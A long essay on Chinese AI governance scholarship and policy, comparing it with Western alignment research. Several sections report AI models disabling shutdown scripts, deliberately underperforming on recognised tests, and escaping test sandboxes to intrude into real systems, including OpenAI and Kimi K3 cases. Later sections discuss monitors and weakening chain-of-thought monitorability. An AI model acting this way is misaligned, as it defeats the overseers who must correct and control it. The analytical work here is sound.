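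Zhang and Chen conclude that sovereign AI has markedly improved such countries' technology. Their evidence is mostly plans, laws and promised investments, and they do not compare the two countries with others that did less. GoTo's data may be in Jakarta, but a Chinese company runs the data centre. Zhang and Chen accept such arrangements because they want states to control technology rather than own all of it. By this point, though, they mostly mean control over supply chains, whereas their argument began with models whose behaviour nobody can predict.

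They also recommend open Chinese models to developing countries, partly because governments can inspect the code and check that the output suits their values. But inspecting the code would not reveal the false storm warnings or the shop agent's second login. Chinese companies would also gain customers from this advice, as Nvidia does from Huang's.

Wang Zhenyu (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, explains the rise of sovereign AI differently. Wang compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and argues that leaders build up the state when they believe they are in a race. The sharper the rivalry they perceive, the more they invest in the four capacities on Tang Shiping's list. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacity, so the comparison cannot show what governments do when they perceive little rivalry. But if Wang is right, sovereign AI is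 partly a product of the race, and each new national programme may make other governments feel further behind.

### Choosing which risk to fear

Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a China Daily article reposted by CISS, argues that defining AI's risks has become part of the competition between states. Dong uses this to explain why experts from many countries agree that AI may threaten human survival and then go home to compete. People can measure the blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can prove whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or superintelligence, so each party can stress the danger that suits it.

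According to Dong, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe stresses ethics, building on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise the problems their own researchers work on.

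Dong deserves credit for including China. But a risk can be real even if the people who name it have a motive for doing so. Dong accepts that technical research and emergency plans are necessary however people define the risks.

Dong's account of the United States also fits its companies better than its government at the time, which refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025. In 2026 Xiao Qian of CISS described a wider shift in Britain and the United States from "AI safety" to "AI security". Both terms could be translated as *anquan*, so Xiao translates the second as 安全化 ("securitisation"), the process of turning something into a security issue. Xiao thinks the shift has made international cooperation harder.

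Dong considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and proposes "competitive governance laboratories" in which countries try different rules and learn from the results. This would work well for biased hiring software, because one country's mistake would mostly harm its own applicants and other countries could avoid repeating it. But if a country's rules failed to prevent loss of control of an AI system, that system might spread beyond the country's borders.

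### Misuse by non-state groups

Rival governments can more easily agree on the danger from terrorists and criminals. CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026) collects six essays that followed talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Xiao argues that the main danger is that models can bring together scattered expert knowledge, so that attackers need less skill, rather than that they create a new weapon. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, finds that terrorists' use of language models is still piecemeal and experimental. Lu Chuanying, of Tongji University, warns that governments may react to the threat by loosening their own limits on AI to stay ahead, which would make the race between them worse.

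Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral student at CISS, partly defends the nuclear analogy. Zheng notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, but that the system around it also helped keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. Governments controlled the materials, took responsibility for their own laboratories and companies, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng thinks AI is too cheap and commercial for material controls, but would still hold governments responsible for preventing misuse and have them agree on which uses nobody should tolerate.

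Sun comes closer to the old kind of control and proposes international export controls on powerful models and key equipment, as well as identity checks on customers who rent computers to train large models. Sun sees some value in the American export framework of January 2025 because such rules, although they mainly serve competition, can keep powerful models from unidentified users. Su and Jia cite the same framework as a Cold War mistake that would push China to develop its own technology. The framework could have had both effects, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, just before most companies had to comply.

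Xiao prefers to decide how to release each model individually. Developers would test what a model can do before publishing it, release it in stages and hold back the most dangerous abilities. These tests could also reveal signs that a model might escape control. Sun's identity checks would help less with that risk, because they are meant to catch suspicious customers, and a respected laboratory's model might also escape.

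### What could China and the United States agree on?

In the same collection, Qi sets three conditions for cooperation between the two countries. It should deal with specific dangers rather than political values, proceed in small steps, and leave room for legitimate development. Even without a treaty, for example, each country could require its AI developers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Regulators and researchers could hold limited technical exchanges, and experts could work through possible crises in unofficial talks. Zheng wants a list of "red lines" that starts from an agreement in Lima in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both essays first appeared in English in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, alongside work by American participants in the talks.

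In CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao looks beyond misuse and names loss of control among the risks that no country can manage alone. Xiao suggests talks on safety standards, risk evaluation, crisis communication and ways to build confidence.

These proposals would require little of either country's laboratories. Zheng states that the aim is not to limit the other side's ability to develop AI, and neither Qi nor Xiao proposes a joint limit on training more capable models. This makes agreement easier but lets the race continue. The military stakes help explain the caution. Qi (2026) points out in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that both governments see AI as a key factor in the future balance of power.

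The two governments have moved in the direction these scholars suggest. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, stalled, according to Zheng. In May 2026 their leaders agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue. During Xi's visit to the United States that September, they agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

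The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Qi noted in 2025 that scholars and policy experts were already discussing the hotline as a model. So the Cold War may be a better guide to how rivals should talk about AI than to how they could limit it.

If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and broke into the other's electricity network, the second government would probably suspect an attack. The first government could call to explain that nobody had ordered the break-in, but only if it knew about the escape and was willing to admit it. The second government would also have to believe the explanation, even though a real attacker would give the same one. Such calls would be more useful if the two governments agreed in advance which records a laboratory must keep and show to the other side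 after an incident.

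## How are the scholarship and official policy connected?

During a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI "must be kept under human control", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). An expert committee under Xue Lan had written almost the same words five years earlier. Xi may have taken them from the scholars, but scholars also take many of their phrases from Xi. Knowing who used a phrase first and who drafted the official texts helps to tell who influenced whom.

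### How the official wording changed

In 2019, Xue's committee drafted eight governance principles, the fifth of which was 安全可控, "safe and controllable". The committee asked developers to make AI more transparent, explainable and reliable, which is mostly a matter of product quality. China's leaders had used similar phrases for years. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the safety of the systems themselves.

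In September 2021 the committee published six ethical norms, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi put nearly the same words into the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international governance, in October 2023. In July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Sheehan infers that they had large disasters in mind, because the call came in a passage on public safety, after food, medicines and biological hazards. But the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms instead.

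The standards committee TC260 issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework that September to carry out Xi's initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework contained the scenario that Li Qiang later used to define loss of control. Its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

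In version 2.0, a year later, the drafters added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. They also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer note that the countermeasures included circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and that an appendix called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages.

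In May 2026 China's internet regulator (the CAC) and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" alongside familiar security problems such as poisoned data.

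At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and said that AI should always remain under human control. The quoted translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. Its preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, as models improve their own learning. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) about whether the trend's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control.

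The drafters also describe three reported behaviours. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working. Others recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 lists such behaviour, along with made-up answers, among the flaws of models themselves.

This is a considerable change from the 2024 description of a machine that becomes self-aware and competes with humanity. None of the three cases requires consciousness, so the new description accounts for Li Guojie's point that an unconscious system can be dangerous too. It is also testable, because engineers can check whether a model tampers with a shutdown script but not whether it is about to become self-aware.

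### Which of these texts bind anyone?

| Text | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Governance principles (2019), ethical norms (2021) | Expert committee of the science ministry | Advice |
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Xi Jinping | Diplomatic statement, with no duties for developers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 (2024–26) | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | Voluntary, but a source for later standards |
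| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | CAC and other agencies | Official expectations, without penalties of their own |
| Speech in Shanghai (July 2026) | Xi Jinping | Political direction for officials, not law |

The guidelines on agents come closest to a binding rule, but a regulator could not fine a developer just for ignoring them. Under China's law on administrative penalties, only laws, regulations and formal departmental rules can create a penalty, so the regulator would have to find that the developer had breached one of those.

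The framework can still affect companies. In CCTV News' interview *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can hold companies to. Wen also says companies that follow it may win more trust from users.

Parts of the framework can also become standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to put it into practice. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

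The labels, however, only identify AI-generated pictures and text. They do not stop an agent that has escaped from a test environment. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. Developers in China therefore have clear legal duties about chatbots' political content, but mostly just advice on how to respond if an agent does not shut down.

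### Zhong Yan and the question of blame

A week after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published Zhong Yan's essay *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (2026). The essay responds to news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong compares OpenAI's models to a student who runs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

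Most of the essay explains the danger rather well. Zhong writes that the models had no malice and were only pursuing a narrow goal. Even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, hundreds of small actions can add up to something its designers never imagined. Zhong cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 per cent. Zhong also cites Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who regard the risk as real.

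Near the end, Zhong argues that the European Union regulates AI too strictly, which hurts innovation, while the United States leaves it to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong blames the American approach for the incident, treating it as proof that this approach can let AI get out of control.

One incident cannot prove this. By Zhong's own account, OpenAI's researchers had lowered the safety limits to test how well the models could attack, and a state laboratory might do the same. The problem is also not only American. Reuters reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a testing sandbox.

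Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at CAICT, the industry ministry's research body, later explained such incidents without blaming any country's politics. Hu's article *AI越界警示* (2026), published in a newspaper of the state news agency, reports that CAICT repeated the tests and that some frontier models again attacked real systems without permission under particular conditions. Hu blames weak barriers around the model and training that rewards finishing a task more than finishing it properly, and adds that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for cutting off its network connection. Hu thinks the incidents show that safety has fallen behind ability, not that AI is generally out of control.

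Zhong's proposals are milder than the diagnosis. Zhong writes that leading companies should develop AI cautiously and install guardrails, and that agents should have clear limits and leave a record of what they do. Zhong rules out refusing to develop AI and wants countries to encourage open-source models. Two months later, TC260's drafters were more wary of open-source models, writing that users can remove their safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy.

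### Qing Yuan's one sentence

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published a stronger warning in Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical problems of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival.

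The essay has about 65 sentences, and only this one describes the danger. In another, Qing mentions that advanced agents seem to keep evolving by themselves. The rest is about forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, autonomous weapons, slow negotiations, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the venture capital, and complains about unnamed countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs.

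The remedies suit these other problems better. Qing recommends shared tools for finding software flaws and detecting deepfakes, computing power and training for developing countries, and freedom for each country to choose how it regulates AI. Qing says AI's values should come from "the common values of all humanity", a phrase that leaves open who decides what those are. Qing also calls for monitoring, early warning, emergency response and safety red lines, but does not say where the lines should be.

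Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing would have them begin by cooperating on easy subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing does not ask anyone to slow AI development. Cooperation on flood forecasts might build trust, but it would not show either government what the other's laboratories are doing. If frontier models are already escaping human control, starting with the easiest subjects could leave the most urgent one until last.

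According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment nevertheless calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. It also notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence.

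Sheehan's judgement is fair if it concerns what the party is willing to print. Officials and scholars who want to work on loss of control can now quote the sentence, which is useful in a system where people like to start from an approved text, but it creates no duty for anyone. "Qing Yuan" and "Zhong Yan" are probably pen names, which are common in party publications, so readers cannot tell whether a scholar wrote either piece.

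### Who drafted the documents?

The clearest evidence that scholars shape policy is that some are on record as having helped to write it. Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. Zeng Yi, who wants to slow the development of superintelligence, is also a member. Sheehan explains that such roles are common in China, where academics largely fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives have less say in public debates than in the United States.

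A larger and more technical group wrote the frameworks. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 list universities, research laboratories, companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and technical bodies close to the government. Lin (2025) describes a similar mixture in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the science ministry's newspaper.

In *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said that the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own centre for data and technical support had helped TC260 with version 3.0 of the framework. Staff of both later explained the framework on state television. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the technical centre said China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data and hidden flaws in open-source components,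 and of the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun of the academy wanted companies' own tests backed by outside checks and spot inspections.

These are the concerns of people who test systems. TC260's draft guide *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), on the safe use of AI, gives a similar impression. It lists 22 organisations as drafters, including two state banks, several ministries' data centres, Huawei and Xiaomi, but no university.

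Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 of the framework that called extreme risks one of the new version's most important additions. The commentary shows how an influential scholar reads the framework and may affect how officials apply it, but an explanation written afterwards is not evidence that Hong added those risks to it.

In September 2026, CCTV News asked Zeng, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS and Liu Dian of Fudan to discuss agents that overstep their limits, in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). Zeng explained that AI may choose unacceptable means without intending to hurt anyone, because it has learned them from people's behaviour online. State television probably wouldn't have broadcast this if officials wanted to keep the subject quiet, but the producers may simply have needed experts after the event.

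### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in Paris in February 2025, is the best-documented effort by Chinese experts to build their own institution. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of documents. It traces the association to a small group who had warned of catastrophic risks for years and saw an opening when Britain and the United States founded safety institutes in 2023.

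They profile four people. Andrew Yao and Zeng are computer scientists, Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue is the only governance scholar. Yao told a 2024 conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

The people with a documented role in policy on loss of control come mostly from computer science, diplomacy and science policy. None of the political scientists who wrote about state capacity or the technological Leviathan is among them, though their ideas may have reached officials by other routes.

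CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its phone number and address belonged to Tsinghua. Unlike the British institute, it did not test models itself. Singer and colleagues conclude that it existed mainly to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly to get a place in international discussions.

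Its name supports this reading, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. The document its founders presented in Paris differs in a similar way. In the English version, they propose "early warning thresholds" for systems that may threaten humanity, but in the Chinese they ask only for warnings about such systems.

Both versions also say that the international community should have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. Neither of the two party-journal essays repeats this proposal or makes one as bold, which is some evidence that the group does not have great influence over the party's language.

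CnAISDA has had more success with voluntary commitments. In July 2025 it held a session at the World AI Conference, where CAICT, Tsinghua and others presented a new version of the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. The new version added commitments to prevent frontier risks and increase international cooperation, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The speakers included an official from a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The official's participation fits a guess by Singer and colleagues that the commission was the association's sponsor in government.

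The experts' influence on China's leaders is harder to establish. Singer and colleagues write that an April 2025 speech by Xi, which called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, "suggests" the group may have affected the leadership's thinking. Xi gave the speech two months after the launch in Paris, but Chinese officials already used such language for other dangers. In July 2024 the party's leaders had called for monitoring and early warning of biological hazards in a passage that also covered AI safety. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the words from that passage.

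### What similar wording can show

Shared wording is good evidence of influence only if it is unusual. "Always under human control" is an ordinary thing to want from a machine, and Chinese diplomats also used the phrase about weapons in 2022. Xue's committee published it two years before Xi used it for AI in general, so it may well have passed from the committee to Xi, perhaps through officials who knew both texts, though nobody has documented how.

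A better clue is Xi's advice, in a July 2026 speech, to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险). These are technical categories from TC260's framework. Intrinsic risks come from the model, its data or its hardware, and derivative risks come from AI's wider effects on society. Wen says the derivative risks were added in version 2.0, ten months before the speech. Xi's speechwriters probably took the pair from the framework or from the officials behind it. If so, it was the regulators' technical staff and their advisers who influenced Xi's wording.

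Scholars and officials can also use similar words to mean different things. In July 2024 Xue led the drafting of a report that called AI *safety* a global public good. The report proposed that governments pay for tools that assess risks and share them widely. Two years later Fudan University's *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), an index of countries' AI governance, opened with a quotation from Xi that AI can be an international public good that benefits humanity. Xi's sentence is about sharing AI itself, which a government could do extensively while doing little to share the means of making it safe.

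Shared concerns may also have a common cause. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or escaped from tests. These reports could have alarmed Chinese officials even if no Chinese scholar had written about loss of control.

The political mood also affects policy. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that China's leaders put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT appeared. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the world's best in early 2025, the leaders became more confident and promised better AI laws. On this account, officials were readier to listen to warnings once they no longer feared that Chinese companies were far behind.

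### Scholars who start from official phrases

Officials also influence scholars. Fu Ying's group proposed in 2019 that AI should be safe and controllable. The State Council had already used almost the same words in its 2017 plan, so Fu's group may have borrowed the wording from the government.

The clearest example of such borrowing is a sentence from Xi's July speech, in which he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Zhong copied it word for word a week later. TC260 used it in version 3.0 to explain the principle of preventing loss of control, and Qing repeated it in November. Counting these as four separate statements about human control would be misleading, because three are copies of the first.

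Scholars sometimes build whole projects on official texts. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), another Fudan report, surveys trends in AI governance "since" a global action plan announced by the Chinese government. A team including Gao Qiqi, who wrote about taming AI in 2018, produced the Fudan index. After the quotation from Xi, the index's introduction turns to the approach of artificial general intelligence and the urgency of governing it, which the quotation does not mention.

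Official phrases can therefore leave details for scholars to work out. TC260 called for agreed guidelines on catastrophic AI risks but did not write them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes up that call. It proposes a threshold for catastrophe of billions of dollars in damage, in line with the most serious category in China's plan for natural disasters. It covers both weapons of mass destruction and an AI that escapes its makers, copies itself and gathers power. If regulators adopt that threshold, the scholars will have shaped policy by giving definite content to a phrase that officials wrote first.

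### Development first

Officials who warn about loss of control continue to promote AI. TC260's version 3.0 gives development and safety equal weight, but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Sheehan reports that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an older party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice. AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, which is consistent with official policy.

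Chinese officials and state media reacted more harshly to American calls for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. According to Lee, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), an article in the party newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China.

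*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. These requests gave Chinese officials some reason for that view. They could fear losing control of AI and still reject a plan that would have left their own companies further behind. TC260 published its warning about self-accelerating AI two days after the essay, during the dispute.

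Opinion outside the government was more mixed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers that worried Americans. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. A Chinese company had already encountered some of those risks when Kimi K3 got past its sandbox the month before Amodei's essay.

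## How do the assumptions differ from those of Western alignment research?

Like many Western alignment researchers, Eric Xu expected the dangers of AI to come with more capable models. Chinese governance scholars more often attribute them to careless companies and weak institutions. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported a similar contrast in September 2026, with Americans debating whether frontier AI could threaten humanity and Chinese policymakers largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Chinese governance scholars and Western alignment researchers seldom argue with each other about this difference. They mostly study different parts of the problem, and each group assumes that the parts it doesn't study will be handled.

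### Chains of delegation

Economists call a person who delegates a task the *principal* and the person who takes it on the *agent*, as with a patient and a surgeon. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies this idea to AI. An agent is little help without some freedom to use their own skill or judgement, but that freedom also lets them do harm if they and the principal want different things.

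Korinek and Balwit divide delegation to an AI system into three steps. The principal has to work out what they want and convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. They also distinguish *direct alignment*, with the operator's goals, from *social alignment*, with the interests of everyone affected. This is close to the distinction between the technical and the political problem. In one of their examples, the developer of a social network's recommendation system learns that it is increasing political polarisation and leaves it running, so the system is directly but not socially aligned.

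A country that uses AI usually delegates more than once. The public delegates to the state, the state to a firm, and the firm to a model. Suppose the people of a mountainous province want ambulances to reach everyone. The health ministry hires a company, which trains a model to answer emergency calls and send out the ambulances. An old man in a remote village has a heart attack and waits two hours for help. Any of the three delegations could be at fault:

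- *Public to state:* The ministry told the company to serve the provincial capital first, because senior officials live there.
- *State to firm:* The ministry asked for equal service, but the company kept its ambulances out of the mountains to save fuel.
- *Firm to model:* The company wanted equal service, but it trained the model to reduce the average wait for urgent calls, and the model learned to classify calls from remote villages as not urgent.

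The old man waits just as long whether the ministry asked for the wrong thing or the company could not tell what its model had learned. Better training would not fix the first problem, and a new minister would not fix the second.

If each of the three delegations works 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). Making one of them perfect would raise this only to 81 per cent, so researchers who completely solved their own part of the problem would still leave most of the failures in place.

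| Delegation | Chinese governance scholars | Western alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Public to state | Usually assume that the state serves the public; Tao Dongfeng does not | Usually leave it out, though some study how AI could help a small group seize power |
| State to firm | Study it most, as Xue Lan, Jiang Xiaojuan, and Ling and Ma do | Ask for common standards but mostly leave their design to others |
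| Firm to model | Often treat it as a duty of the firm; Weng Chunlu proposes tools for checking it | Study it most, and usually assume that the firm means well |

### Who controls what?

Chinese governance scholars usually propose sharing control of AI among several groups, with the state coordinating them. Xu Lei (徐, 2026), who studies the ethics of technology at Nanjing Agricultural University, recommends "experimentalist governance", which broadly means setting provisional goals and revising them as people learn what works. Under Xu Lei's proposal, the government coordinates, companies lead, researchers support them and the public takes part. Xu Lei would also exempt some mistakes from liability. This makes sense in a system of trial and error, because firms that expect punishment for every mistake have a reason to hide them.

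In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define two risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in terms of the developer's intent. *Misuse* occurs when a user tells a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. *Misalignment* occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include acting on a bias that the model picked up in training.

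A developer who wants to do harm fits neither definition. If the ambulance company decided to neglect poor villages and its model obeyed, nobody would have acted against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories do not cover every risk, but their definitions still judge everybody else by the developer's intentions.

They also set aside what they call *structural risks*, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, and which none of them could prevent alone by behaving differently. They explain that addressing these risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily provide. Chinese governance scholars write mainly about such norms and institutions.

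The two groups also try to control different things. Xue Lan's work on agile governance began with the regulation of emerging industries, and much of the later work concerns uses of AI, such as facial recognition. A regulator can often control a use without looking inside any model. For example, a health ministry could require a human dispatcher to check every emergency call that a model classifies as not urgent.

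Shah and colleagues want to control the model itself. They would train it to pursue the right goals, with other AI systems helping people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. In case the training fails, they would also treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

The ministry's rule would not apply to a model that caused harm in a laboratory before it was sold. DeepMind's methods could detect such a model, but they would not stop the ministry from buying a cheaper model from a company that did not use those methods.

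### Where failure starts, and how to prove control

In *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University names technical risks, unequal development and incomplete institutions as the main challenges for global governance. Jiang gives most attention to remedies for the last two, such as a leading role for the United Nations and shared computing power for developing countries.

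The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, pays more attention to the technology. Its report on global AI safety, *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, lists models that people cannot explain, that break down in unfamiliar conditions or that attackers can fool. These faults are real, but they are different from a wrong goal. The ambulance model could work in all weather and resist every attacker, yet still reliably classify calls from remote villages as not urgent.

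Alignment researchers are most interested in failures of this kind, which can happen even when the developer means well. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a developer removes race from the training data so that a program will sort job applications without racial bias. The program learns to use names, addresses and schools instead, and its decisions are still biased. Stricter rules on who was responsible for the program would not have helped the developer detect this.

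To tell whether AI is under control, many governance scholars look for responsible bodies and proper procedures, such as the reviews and chain of responsibility that Kang Jingtao and Wang Tong recommend.

Shah and colleagues look for evidence of safety in tests of the model. To guard against misuse, they first test whether the model is capable of severe harm. If it is, a "red team" acts as the attackers and tries to get past its safeguards. The team may know exactly how the safeguards work, to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make. The developer then presents the results in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe, supported by evidence.

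Either kind of evidence can mislead on its own. The ambulance company could name a safety officer, hold every required meeting and file every form while its model still neglected the villages. Or a tester could discover the neglect, but nobody at the company or the ministry might have a duty to act on it.

### Can people trust the overseer?

Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin object that technology companies do not make decisions openly or democratically, but they worry less about whether the state does. In The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School gives one reason this may seem natural in China. Because the party claims to lead everything, people understand it to be responsible for AI's effects on society. In much Western debate, by contrast, talk of inevitable progress lets everyone avoid responsibility.

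Clear responsibility is useful when something goes wrong, because people know whom to blame. But if nobody can remove those responsible, they may find it easier to hide the failure than to correct it. Bequelin also gives reasons to doubt that Chinese officials can always supervise firms well. Officials' careers depend on measurable targets, which some meet by manipulating data. Officials also need firms to provide growth and jobs, while firms need officials for licences and credit.

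The Chinese state can certainly stop a large firm, as it did in 2020 when it suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded. But it may not use that power for the public's benefit. Bequelin sees the case as a warning that officials may enforce rules selectively or use them to settle scores. Economists found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and their work also showed that a state can use AI very competently against its own citizens.

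Alignment researchers' trust in developers has a similar weakness. NYU's *What Went Wrong* quotes Justin Cappos, a computer scientist there, who argues that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls unless their rivals do too. A company that sincerely wants a safe model could still cut testing short because a competitor is about to release its own model.

### What can a regulator learn from developers?

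Both kinds of trust depend on someone being able to see what a model is doing, and this is becoming harder. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study that drew on 25 interviews with experts. According to the study, current oversight methods largely work well on today's systems but depend on features that may not last, such as models that reason in readable text and have a limited ability to game tests. The study identifies more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. Because nobody routinely tracks many of these features, some of the decline could go unnoticed.

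In December the institute followed this with results from its own pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One common safeguard is a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Taylor and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

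Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working on a problem. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Further training can also make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor in this way.

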